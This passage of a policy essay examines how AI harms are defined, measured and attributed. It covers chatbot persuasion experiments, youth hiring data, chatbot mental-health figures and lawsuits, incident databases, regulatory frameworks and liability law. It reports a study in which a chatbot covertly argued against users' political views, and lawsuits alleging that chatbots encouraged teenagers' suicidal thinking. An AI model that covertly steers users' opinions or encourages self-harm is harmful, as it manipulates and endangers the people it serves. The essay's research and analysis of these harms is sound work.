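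All these experiments paid people to have the conversation, whereas a campaign has to get voters to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of doing so, and estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. A $10 million budget would then persuade between 135,000 and 208,000 people instead of 100,000, if the campaign could find enough people willing to talk to its chatbot, which the researchers thought it probably couldn't yet do.

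The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

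Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Part of the reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among the people who did encounter the hidden arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

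In an election where four million of the ten million voters use the same chatbot, applying the 21-point effect to all four million would move 840,000 votes, while the 1-point effect would move 40,000. The 95% interval for the smaller effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 64,000 votes in the wrong direction to 148,000 in the intended one. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. A chatbot that favoured one candidate could convert only the other candidate's supporters, so it would probably move fewer votes.

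Even so, 40,000 people switching sides would overturn a lead of just under 80,000 votes, or 0.8% of the vote. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. An average effect that seems reassuringly small could therefore still change the result, and a recount would not show that it had.

Hidden persuasion of this sort is diffuse, but an auditor could still attribute it to a company because it comes from an instruction the provider wrote. The auditor could look for it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. No similar audit would work if public debate got worse because many models gave slightly wrong summaries without anyone intending it. There would be no instruction to find, and people who never used a chatbot would still hear the errors from friends, journalists and politicians, so they could not serve as an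 unaffected comparison group.

### Entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into five groups. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two highest-ranked groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

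Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main figure, a 19% gap in young people's employment in exposed occupations, follows from those two numbers. If that employment had kept pace with the rest, it would stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89% (1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%). The gap was 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

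They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require. This might mean that something else is hurting graduates, or it might be how AI's effect works. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed the declines on interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues persuasively reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, which would not be expected if interest rates were the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK.

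A more basic difficulty is that AI may also affect the comparison group. Suppose two occupations would each have employed 100 young people, and AI leads employers in the first to hire five fewer. If those five find work in the second, the totals become 95 and 105, and the calculated loss is 1 − 95/105, or 9.5%, although only five people changed occupation and nobody is unemployed. Some of the 10% growth in less exposed work could have happened this way.

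*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a shortfall of 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

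Fewer hires therefore don't have to mean fewer jobs. Suppose a firm of 100 people replaces everyone who leaves. If 20 leave one year and ten leave the next, hiring halves but the firm still employs 100 people. The applicant in the hiring example then has fewer openings to apply for, because she can only get in when someone leaves. Whether this counts as harm depends on the default, as it did for a single rejection. To detect the loss, an assessor would have to measure people's chances of getting a first job, because the number of jobs hasn't changed.

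Statistics Canada has also studied the question, and Mehdi and Frenette (2026) presented its early results in January in *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative*. If any country's data show that youth hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, something other than AI is probably reducing it as well.

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. That conclusion is fair, though the gap in American payrolls deserves more weight now that it has widened for a year. The evidence supports the claim that young people in some countries are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the number of jobs lost to AI.

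This evidence supports even weaker conclusions about particular companies. The exposure ratings describe occupations, and the payroll data doesn't show which employer bought which model. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would help, but a firm already planning to cut junior staff may adopt AI for that reason, so the comparison could wrongly attribute those cuts to AI.

### Chatbots and mental health

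In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

OpenAI's figures are useful, and few other companies have published anything similar, but the figures do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Any service with so many users will have many who are in distress. According to a US government survey, about 5% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2023. To estimate the attributable fraction, meaning the share of crises caused by ChatGPT, a researcher would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without it. ChatGPT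 may have made some of them worse and persuaded others to get help.

Controlled trials can test whether chatbots cause harm, at least for milder outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or a voice. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

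*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a trial with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. Therabot's developers built it for treatment and staff monitored its conversations, so the result may not carry over to general chatbots. Benefits like these could hide real harm in a net figure. If a chatbot helps 1,000 people and injures 1,000 others, the average effect may be zero.

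Trials are almost useless for measuring deaths. At the world average rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides in a group of 981 people followed for four weeks is 0.007. Researchers would have to follow more than 1.1 million people in each group for a year to expect 100 suicides in the comparison group. Ethics committees would also refuse to approve a trial that waited for people to die.

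A harm that kills many people can be hard to detect in population statistics if it adds only slightly to the deaths expected anyway. Suppose a model caused 450 suicides a year among 500 million users, in addition to the roughly 45,000 expected without it. Those 450 deaths would be nine times the number in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the relative risk would be only 1.01 and the attributable fraction about 1%. A comparison group that differed from the users by 1% in age, income or previous illness could hide the whole effect or create a false one.

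Lawsuits try to establish what caused individual deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of his history could be accurate, since someone can have been at risk for years and still have died because of what a chatbot told him.

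Conversation logs make cases of direct harm unusually well documented. A court can read what the model wrote and when, which population data don't show researchers. The court still has to decide what would have happened without the conversations. Under a but-for test, the user's earlier illness may weaken the family's case. The illness would matter less under a material contribution test.

Courts have given little guidance so far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Even a series of verdicts would not yield a rate of harm, because cases reach court only when a family has found the logs and a lawyer thinks them persuasive, and people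 whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

### Incident databases

Public databases collect individual cases more systematically. The nonprofit that runs the AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and searches the news for others. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database across 13 categories of harm, including psychological harm and harm to what people know or believe. But MIT warns that because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses diffuse harms, such as job losses, which accumulate over many incidents.

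Much of this limit comes from how researchers define an AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, wrote a framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, at Georgetown University, and the tracker's original categories draw on CSET's work. The framework requires four elements:

- an entity, such as a person, company or place
- a harm that the entity suffered or might have suffered
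- a direct link from the harm to the behaviour of an AI system
- the AI system itself

A direct harm here must pass a but-for test, meaning that it would not have occurred if the AI system had not been involved or had behaved differently. A human decision can still come between the system and the harm, so fake pornography that someone makes with an AI tool counts. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a driverless metro train in Delhi that hit a wall in 2017. The crash was not an AI harm, even though AI drove the train, because staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance.

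This is a sensible rule for sorting news reports. In the hiring example, it would cover the applicant whom the model rejects outright. But if ten employers with separate screeners reject her, no single system passes the but-for test for the job she lost. For the fall in entry-level hiring, no particular AI system can fill the fourth element.

The database also depends on someone noticing the harm. Hoffmann and Frase found that English-language articles made up more than 99% of its reports in 2023, and they expected it to overrepresent newsworthy events. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian will make the news, but an applicant whom a shared model rejects at ten companies sees only ten rejection emails, with no sign of a harm to report.

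Nobody can calculate a risk from a count of incidents without knowing how often people used the systems. If reports double from 200 to 400 while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. The increase in reports could equally be due to journalists becoming more interested in AI. Incident databases provide good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and an assessor who finds 15 similar cases should take them seriously, but an empty category is much weaker evidence that there is no harm.

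### From a population to a company

A population estimate becomes evidence about a company when researchers can compare its product's users with similar people who didn't use it or who used a different version. Mental health is the most promising case among the diffuse harms, because a chatbot company can randomly vary a feature for millions of users, such as how readily the model ends a long conversation at night, and compare how often each group shows signs of crisis. Deaths would be too rare to count reliably in most such tests, but the company could measure dependence, sleep or distress and attribute any difference between the groups to its design.

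It is also feasible to measure repeated rejection by a shared hiring model, because one vendor may hold most of the records. It is not feasible to measure the job losses caused by each AI company. Researchers can roughly estimate a gap in employment for a group of occupations, and a regulator could divide it between AI companies by market share. But that would assume that every dollar of sales displaces the same amount of work, whether the customer is a call centre or a hospital, and nobody has evidence for that. Nobody has yet produced a credible estimate of the slow decline of public debate, even for a whole population.

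Better records would make some of these harms easier to measure. Economists need to know which employers adopted which AI tools and when, in a form they can match with payroll data. Health researchers need usage figures by age and hours of use, the results of companies' own experiments, and a secure way to link consenting users' records to later diagnoses. Incident databases need figures for total use so that researchers can calculate incident rates from the counts.

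Companies could supply most of these records later if a law required it. But nobody can go back to measure people's skills, moods and political views from before they began to rely on AI. More than a billion people already use these systems, so researchers who want an unexposed comparison group have less time than those who only want better access to company data.

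## What each definition gives companies and regulators reason to do

The table shows which levels of the hiring example each of the main frameworks counts. At level A the model rejects the applicant outright, at B a recruiter rejects her because of a low score, at C every employer rejects her, and at D entry-level hiring changes across the market.

| Framework | Causal test | Interests protected | Threshold | Baseline | Levels counted |
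|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, risk management | Foreseeable risks that the provider can reduce | Health, safety, fundamental rights | None; remaining risk must be acceptable | None stated | A and B; C arguably |
| EU AI Act, incident reports (draft guidance) | But-for, direct or indirect | Life, health, infrastructure, property, environment, fundamental rights | Serious harm; breaches of rights "on a large scale" | The same events without the incident | A to C, if the model discriminates on a large scale |
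| EU Code of Practice | Risk stems from the model and is specific to advanced capabilities | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Significant impact on the EU market | Less advanced models, on the strict reading | None for certain; C and D if the provider so decides |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Uplift, raised odds or plausible contribution, depending on the threat | Human survival, stability of global systems | The gravest harms, without figures | AI models of 2023, for the higher weapons threshold | None, short of a global collapse |
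| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Plausible pathway to a "net new" harm | Life, health, money | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of 2021 | None |
| California's and New York's laws | Material contribution, in a single incident | Life, health, property | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Public information, leaving out other foundation models | None |
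| Canada's questionnaire | Staff estimate what the decision will do | Rights, dignity, health, economic interests, ecosystems | None; the score sets the duties | None stated | A and B |
| New York City's audit | Gap in pass rates between groups | Equal treatment by race and sex | None | The group with the highest pass rate | Group gaps at A and C, and at B if the score outweighs other criteria |
| EU Digital Services Act | Effects stemming from a service's design, functioning or use | Rights, elections, public debate, health, minors | No figures | None stated | None, because a screener is not a platform |

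Level D doesn't clearly count under any framework. The Digital Services Act has one of the loosest causal tests and protects some of the broadest interests, but nothing here counts under it because it doesn't apply to the product. Which products a law covers can therefore matter as much as how it defines harm.

### Paying for harm that nobody can trace

*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) models how companies behave when a court can see a harm but not its cause. One of its examples is a lung cancer that might have come from smoking, medical X-rays or a chemical plant.

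In the earlier example, a product raises yearly cases of an illness from 200 to 300. If each case costs €100,000, the product adds €10 million of harm, but the chance that it caused any one patient's illness is only one third. If each claimant has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, all 300 lose and the company pays nothing. If the company instead pays in proportion to the probability, each patient gets a third of €100,000 and the company pays €10 million in total.

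A precaution that costs €4 million and prevents the 100 extra cases is worth taking. The company saves €6 million by taking it under the proportional rule, but loses €4 million under the more-likely-than-not rule, because it would owe nothing even without the precaution.

The more-likely-than-not rule can also make a company pay for more harm than it caused. If cases rise from 200 to 600, the probability that the product caused any one patient's case is two thirds, so all 600 patients win and the company pays €60 million for €40 million of added harm. It might then withdraw a product that was worth €50 million to it and its customers.

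The incentives are most distorted near the dividing line, which is 400 cases in this example. A company with 410 cases owes €41 million, but it owes nothing if it prevents 11 of them. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to €41 million to prevent €1.1 million of harm. After that, it has no financial reason to prevent the other 199 extra cases, which account for €19.9 million of harm.

When several companies contribute to a harm, even a very large one can go uncompensated. Suppose five companies' products together raise cases from 200 to 600, and no patient can tell whose product was responsible. Each company accounts for 80 of the 600 cases, or 13%, so every claim fails. Proportional liability would charge each company €8 million. California's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in 1980 for DES, a drug for pregnant women that gave some of their daughters cancer decades later.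 The daughters could show that the drug had caused their illness but often couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share.

Proportional liability depends on a good estimate of the extra cases. If the company persuades a court that 280 people would have fallen ill anyway, when the true number is 200, its liability falls from €10 million to €2 million, and the €4 million precaution would no longer save it money. The company also holds most of the records that could settle the dispute.

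Another difficulty is that a court could overcharge the ten employers at level C by assessing them separately. Each rejection alone deprived the applicant of a 10% chance of a job. If the job was worth €30,000 to her, a court might charge each employer €3,000, or €30,000 in all. But she could have taken only one job, so the ten rejections together deprived her of a 65% chance of a job, worth about €19,500. A court would have to assess the employers together and charge each about €1,950.

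Shavell's model predicts behaviour from expected payments, but real companies also care about their reputations, insurers and regulators. Most of the frameworks in the table impose duties to test and report rather than to pay. The same problem can still arise wherever a duty starts at a fixed threshold. A developer in California still has reason to care whether an incident's casualties fall above or below 50, but no extra reason under that definition to care how far below.

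### Incentives under a narrow definition

The best documented effect of a narrow definition is investment in tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have built detailed tests around their thresholds, and OpenAI paused some training after early evidence that a model might cross one. It is harder to show that the definition caused this investment, because a developer would probably have tested whether its models could help with weapons under any sensible policy. One hint that the definition matters is that OpenAI published ratings for persuasion while it was a tracked category, but now calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

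A narrow definition also gives companies a reason not to study certain links. In the example with 300 cases, the company owes nothing as long as nobody shows that its product more than doubled the risk, so a study can't reduce what it owes but might increase it. This is mostly an inference from the rule, because a company that decides against a study leaves little evidence of its motive. According to its internal documents, TikTok ran experiments on screen time but left the results out of its EU report, which suggests that it was more reluctant to publish the findings than to do the research.

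The incentive to put a person between the output and the harm is also inferred. Under New York City's rules, an employer can take a tool outside the law by giving a recruiter's opinion as much weight as the tool's score. Few employers posted audits, but nobody knows how many had arranged their hiring this way. California's law similarly counts crimes that a model commits only if they happen without meaningful human oversight.

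Adding a person can help if that person has time to disagree with the system. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each of the 2,404 applications for an average position in the pymetrics data would need 80 hours. An employer that wanted only legal protection could allow far less time. The EU's draft guidance on incidents counts indirect harm, so a vendor gains little protection from having a recruiter sign off.

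Companies' attempts to pass duties downstream are better documented, at least in their requests to lawmakers. Microsoft wanted the EU's Code limited to risks that a provider can assess at the level of the model, which would have left most discrimination risks to the companies that build and use products. The request has some merit, because an employer knows things about a job that the model's developer doesn't. But if the employer can't inspect the model, a rule that makes either of them solely responsible gives the duty to someone who lacks information the other has.

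Narrow definitions also give regulators little reason to widen them. An official who receives reports only of large, traceable harms has a clear basis for acting on those but no data on other harms. If someone proposes a wider definition, the official can truthfully reply that there is little evidence of a problem. This is an inference, but California's law fits it, since the state reviews its definition of a frontier model every year but has no matching duty to count smaller harms.

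### Incentives under a broad definition

Broad duties tend to produce general reports, and the platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act are good evidence. Nobody can refute a company's statement that its feed "may affect well-being," whereas reporting that 8% of users saw five sad videos in a row gives the regulator a number to ask about next year. Vague rules also contribute, as companies complain, but companies would have an incentive to stay general even if the guidance were better.

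Companies and agencies can also blame harm on causes they share with others. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework partly because persuasion needed solutions at a societal level, and Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat rated a hiring tool's economic effect as minimal partly because the labour market determines people's prospects. Only a few such cases are on record, and how common they are remains a guess. The excuse is hard to police because it is sometimes correct. For example, interest rates affect hiring, and an assessor who ignored them would exaggerate the effect of AI.

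A broad duty leaves more to the regulator's discretion, because almost every company has some effect that it could have examined more closely. The European Commission has to choose which of these omissions to pursue. It got its quickest result in a case where TikTok hadn't written an assessment, and it fined Temu over dangerous goods, which inspectors can buy and test. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with cases like these, so enforcement of a broad law may in practice focus on the harms that a narrow law would count.

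### US environmental review as a test

Comparing frameworks can't isolate the effect of a definition, because so much else differs between them. US environmental review is a better test because the government has changed the definition several times under the same law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued binding rules for these reviews in 1978. Agencies had to consider indirect effects, which occur later or farther away, and cumulative effects, which a project has when combined with other past, present and foreseeable actions. If an agency approves a highway, the felled trees are a direct effect and the suburbs that grow along the road are an indirect one. If runoff from the road reaches a river that three other roads already pollute, the combined pollution is a cumulative effect.

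In July 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality removed both categories. Its new rule required a "reasonably close causal relationship", not just a but-for link. The Council restored the categories in April 2022, then withdrew all its rules in February 2025. It confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), mainly on the ground that it lacked authority to bind other agencies. Each agency now follows its own procedures. In September 2025 the Council issued non-binding advice that agencies need not analyse other projects separate in time or place, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*.

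The Supreme Court had narrowed the duty in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court held that the board should also have studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the effects of refining the oil elsewhere. These effects pass a but-for test fairly easily, since the line was meant to expand oil production. The Supreme Court still ruled 8–0 that the board had done enough. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that indirect effects can fall outside a review if a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". Pollution from the railway itself may still count, even if it drifts a long way.

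The Court also told judges to defer to agencies about where to draw the line. The ruling therefore narrowed what agencies must study and gave them more discretion, so narrow definitions can leave room for discretion too. An agency may still study more than the minimum.

Kranz and Perls warn that the ruling blurs the difference between separate projects and one project that an agency has split up to make its effects look small. If a 60-mile road destroys 30 hectares of wetland, six ten-mile sections might destroy five hectares each, and the agency could call each loss minor. The Court assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining in their own reviews, but Kranz and Perls point out that the Court gave no evidence for this and that more projects may become exempt.

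Critics of the broad definition say it makes reviews long and slow. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019) found that draft impact statements averaged 586 pages without appendices, with a median of 403. All of those statements were written while the broad definition was in force, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much shorter they would have been under a narrow one.

The evidence on delay gives the critics less support. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports the median time from the announcement of a review to the final statement, by the year in which agencies finished:

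| Year finished | Median time (years) | Definition in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 | Broad |
| 2020 | 3.0 | Broad until September, then narrow |
| 2021 | 2.5 | Narrow |
| 2022 | 2.8 | Narrow until May, then broad |
| 2023 | 2.5 | Broad |
| 2024 | 2.2 | Broad |

The median review time fell by more than a year between 2019 and 2024, although the broad definition applied in both years. The quicker half of the 2024 reviews also took place mostly after the broad definition had returned. This suggests that other factors, such as staff, funding and the two-year deadline that Congress set in 2023, matter more than the definition. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that such data will take several more years to show the full effect of reforms, because many recent reviews began before them. Most reviews finished in 2021, for example, had started under the old definition. The figures show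 that a broad definition doesn't necessarily make reviews slow, but it could still have a moderate effect.

A full statement is not always slow, either. According to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, about 60% of the wind and solar projects in one sample completed the process within two years, and their developers also faced long delays outside that process.

Litigation probably explains part of the length of environmental impact statements. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that close review by judges had led "litigation-averse agencies" to write ever longer statements. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* counted about 39 appeals a year between 2013 and 2022, of which agencies won about 80%. On average, an appeal ended 4.2 years after the review was published. *The Procedural Hangover*, also from the Breakthrough Institute, covered more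 than 1,400 cases and found that the median project spent a year and seven months in legal proceedings.

Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) objects that this research looks only at projects that ended up in court, so it can't show how often a review leads to a lawsuit. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* starts with the projects instead. Nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects with full impact statements were challenged in court, and the agencies usually won. That is a heavy burden for the largest projects, but about 99% of environmental reviews are shorter than a full statement, so the rate for federal projects in general may be much lower.

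Agencies have won federal appeals more often since *Seven County*. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* reports that agencies won 71% of appeals in all of 2025 and 92% of those decided after the ruling, which implies a rate below 60% before it. Only about a dozen of the appeals were decided after the ruling, so the size of the change is uncertain. The effect is clearer in individual rulings. Earlier in the year, an appeals court faulted the Forest Service for failing to discuss the combined effects of two forest projects. After *Seven County*, another court rejected a demand to study the indirect upstream effects of a gas pipeline, saying the demand ran "headlong" into the Supreme Court's correction.

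It is too early to know whether fewer people will sue. Kranz and Perls think litigation could even increase if agencies use the ruling to cut short their reviews and public consultation. There is also no good measure of what the narrower reviews miss, because an agency that doesn't study an effect leaves no estimate to compare with what happens later.

The burdens of environmental review may not carry over to AI. Opponents of a railway can ask a court to stop it because the agency's assessment was inadequate. Under Canada's questionnaire, nobody can ask a court to stop an AI system merely by showing that the assessment left out the labour market, and under the Digital Services Act the Commission handles most enforcement against the largest platforms. A lawmaker who wants companies to examine diffuse harms without writing 586 pages could keep the broad definition and limit who can sue over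 an assessment's contents.

### Presumptions of causation in EU law

Another approach keeps a narrow causal link but makes it easier to prove. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer that wasn't careless can still be liable for damage from a defect.

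The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 eases that burden with several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

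The shortcut most relevant to AI applies when proof would be excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is "likely", so someone injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works inside. The Directive says that a court "shall presume" the defect or causal link in such cases, although the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, says that a court "may decide" to do so.

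The presumption changes the threshold for liability but does not remove it, so how much it helps claimants depends on what probability judges consider likely. The Directive notes that national law often demands a high degree of probability. If a court required 90% and had only population data, a claimant would need evidence that the defect had multiplied the risk by ten. If it required just over 50%, evidence that the defect had slightly more than doubled the risk would be enough. Neither threshold would help the 300 patients in Shavell's example, whose probability of causation is one third. If a court did accept one third as likely, the company would owe the full €30 million for €10 million of added harm.

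The Directive weakens some of the incentives that narrow definitions create. A company gains little by putting a person between its system's output and the harm, because another party's contribution doesn't reduce the company's liability. If a diagnostic system is defective and a doctor carelessly accepts its wrong result, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. Shifting liability to companies later in the supply chain is also harder, because the maker of a defective component and the company that built it into a product can both owe the full amount. Neither can use a contract with the victim to avoid this liability.

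Companies still have an incentive to avoid learning about defects, but it is weaker. A company can't defend itself by saying that it didn't itself know about a defect, because the test is whether the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed it. A court can also order the company to compile evidence from its existing records. But this duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the company probably wouldn't have to run an experiment that it had chosen not to run.

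The Directive protects a narrow set of interests: it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination and pure economic loss don't trigger liability by themselves, so the applicant in the hiring example has no claim under the Directive, even if many employers reject her.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped her. It covered claims based on fault, and the Commission gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example. If a vendor had breached a duty of care and the breach had probably influenced its model's output, a court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss, which is the hardest part at level C because each employer could argue that she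 probably wouldn't have got its job anyway. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Her claim now depends on ordinary law on discrimination and data protection, and on each country's rules on fault.

### Broad monitoring and shared duties

A lawmaker could also use a broad definition to gather information and a narrow one to decide who pays damages. An AI company would have to report usage figures, the results of its own experiments and signs of diffuse harm, and would face a fine for hiding them. It would pay damages only for harm that someone could trace to it.

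Reporting under a broad definition would give regulators data they don't get under a narrow one. It would work less well if every honest report became evidence in a lawsuit. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which has run since 1976, is a partial model. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI companies that report a problem early could be similarly protected from fines. The protection shouldn't cover victims' compensation claims, because a company could then escape them by filing a report.

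Monitoring alone doesn't give the company a financial reason to spend €4 million on the precaution, since it still owes nothing for the 100 extra cases. A regulator with good data could require the precaution, or charge a levy of €10 million and waive it for companies that take the precaution. Either would create the incentive without the regulator having to decide which patients the product made ill. The regulator needs a credible estimate of the added harm to set the levy, so a levy is more realistic for a chatbot feature that a company can test on randomly chosen users than for job losses.

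Companies in a sector could share the duty to assess harms that none of them can see alone. EU chemicals law similarly requires companies that register the same substance to share data and normally to file jointly. At level C, the ten employers and their vendor could give applicant records to an independent statistician, who would count the people rejected by all ten. The statistician could publish the count without showing the employers one another's applicants, which would reduce the risks to privacy and competition. If the study cost €500,000, split equally, each of the 11 would pay about €45,000.

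A shared duty also addresses part of the collective-action problem that Anthropic describes, because no company falls behind by doing work that its rivals must do too. But each member of the group has an incentive to free-ride by leaving the others to find a solution, and the least cooperative member may delay the study. A regulator would need the power to set the method, divide the cost and demand the records.

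Regulators could handle level D the way agencies handle some environmental reviews, by writing one broad assessment for a whole programme that later reviews of individual projects can refer to. The US government did this in 2012 for solar power on public land in six southwestern states. A labour ministry could study AI in entry-level hiring across the market every two years, using payroll data that no vendor holds. Each vendor would then have to explain only how its product affects the problems in that study, such as repeated rejection or applicants learning to game the screen. The ministry would still have to decide what to do if entry-level jobs kept disappearing even though every vendor had given a satisfactory explanation.
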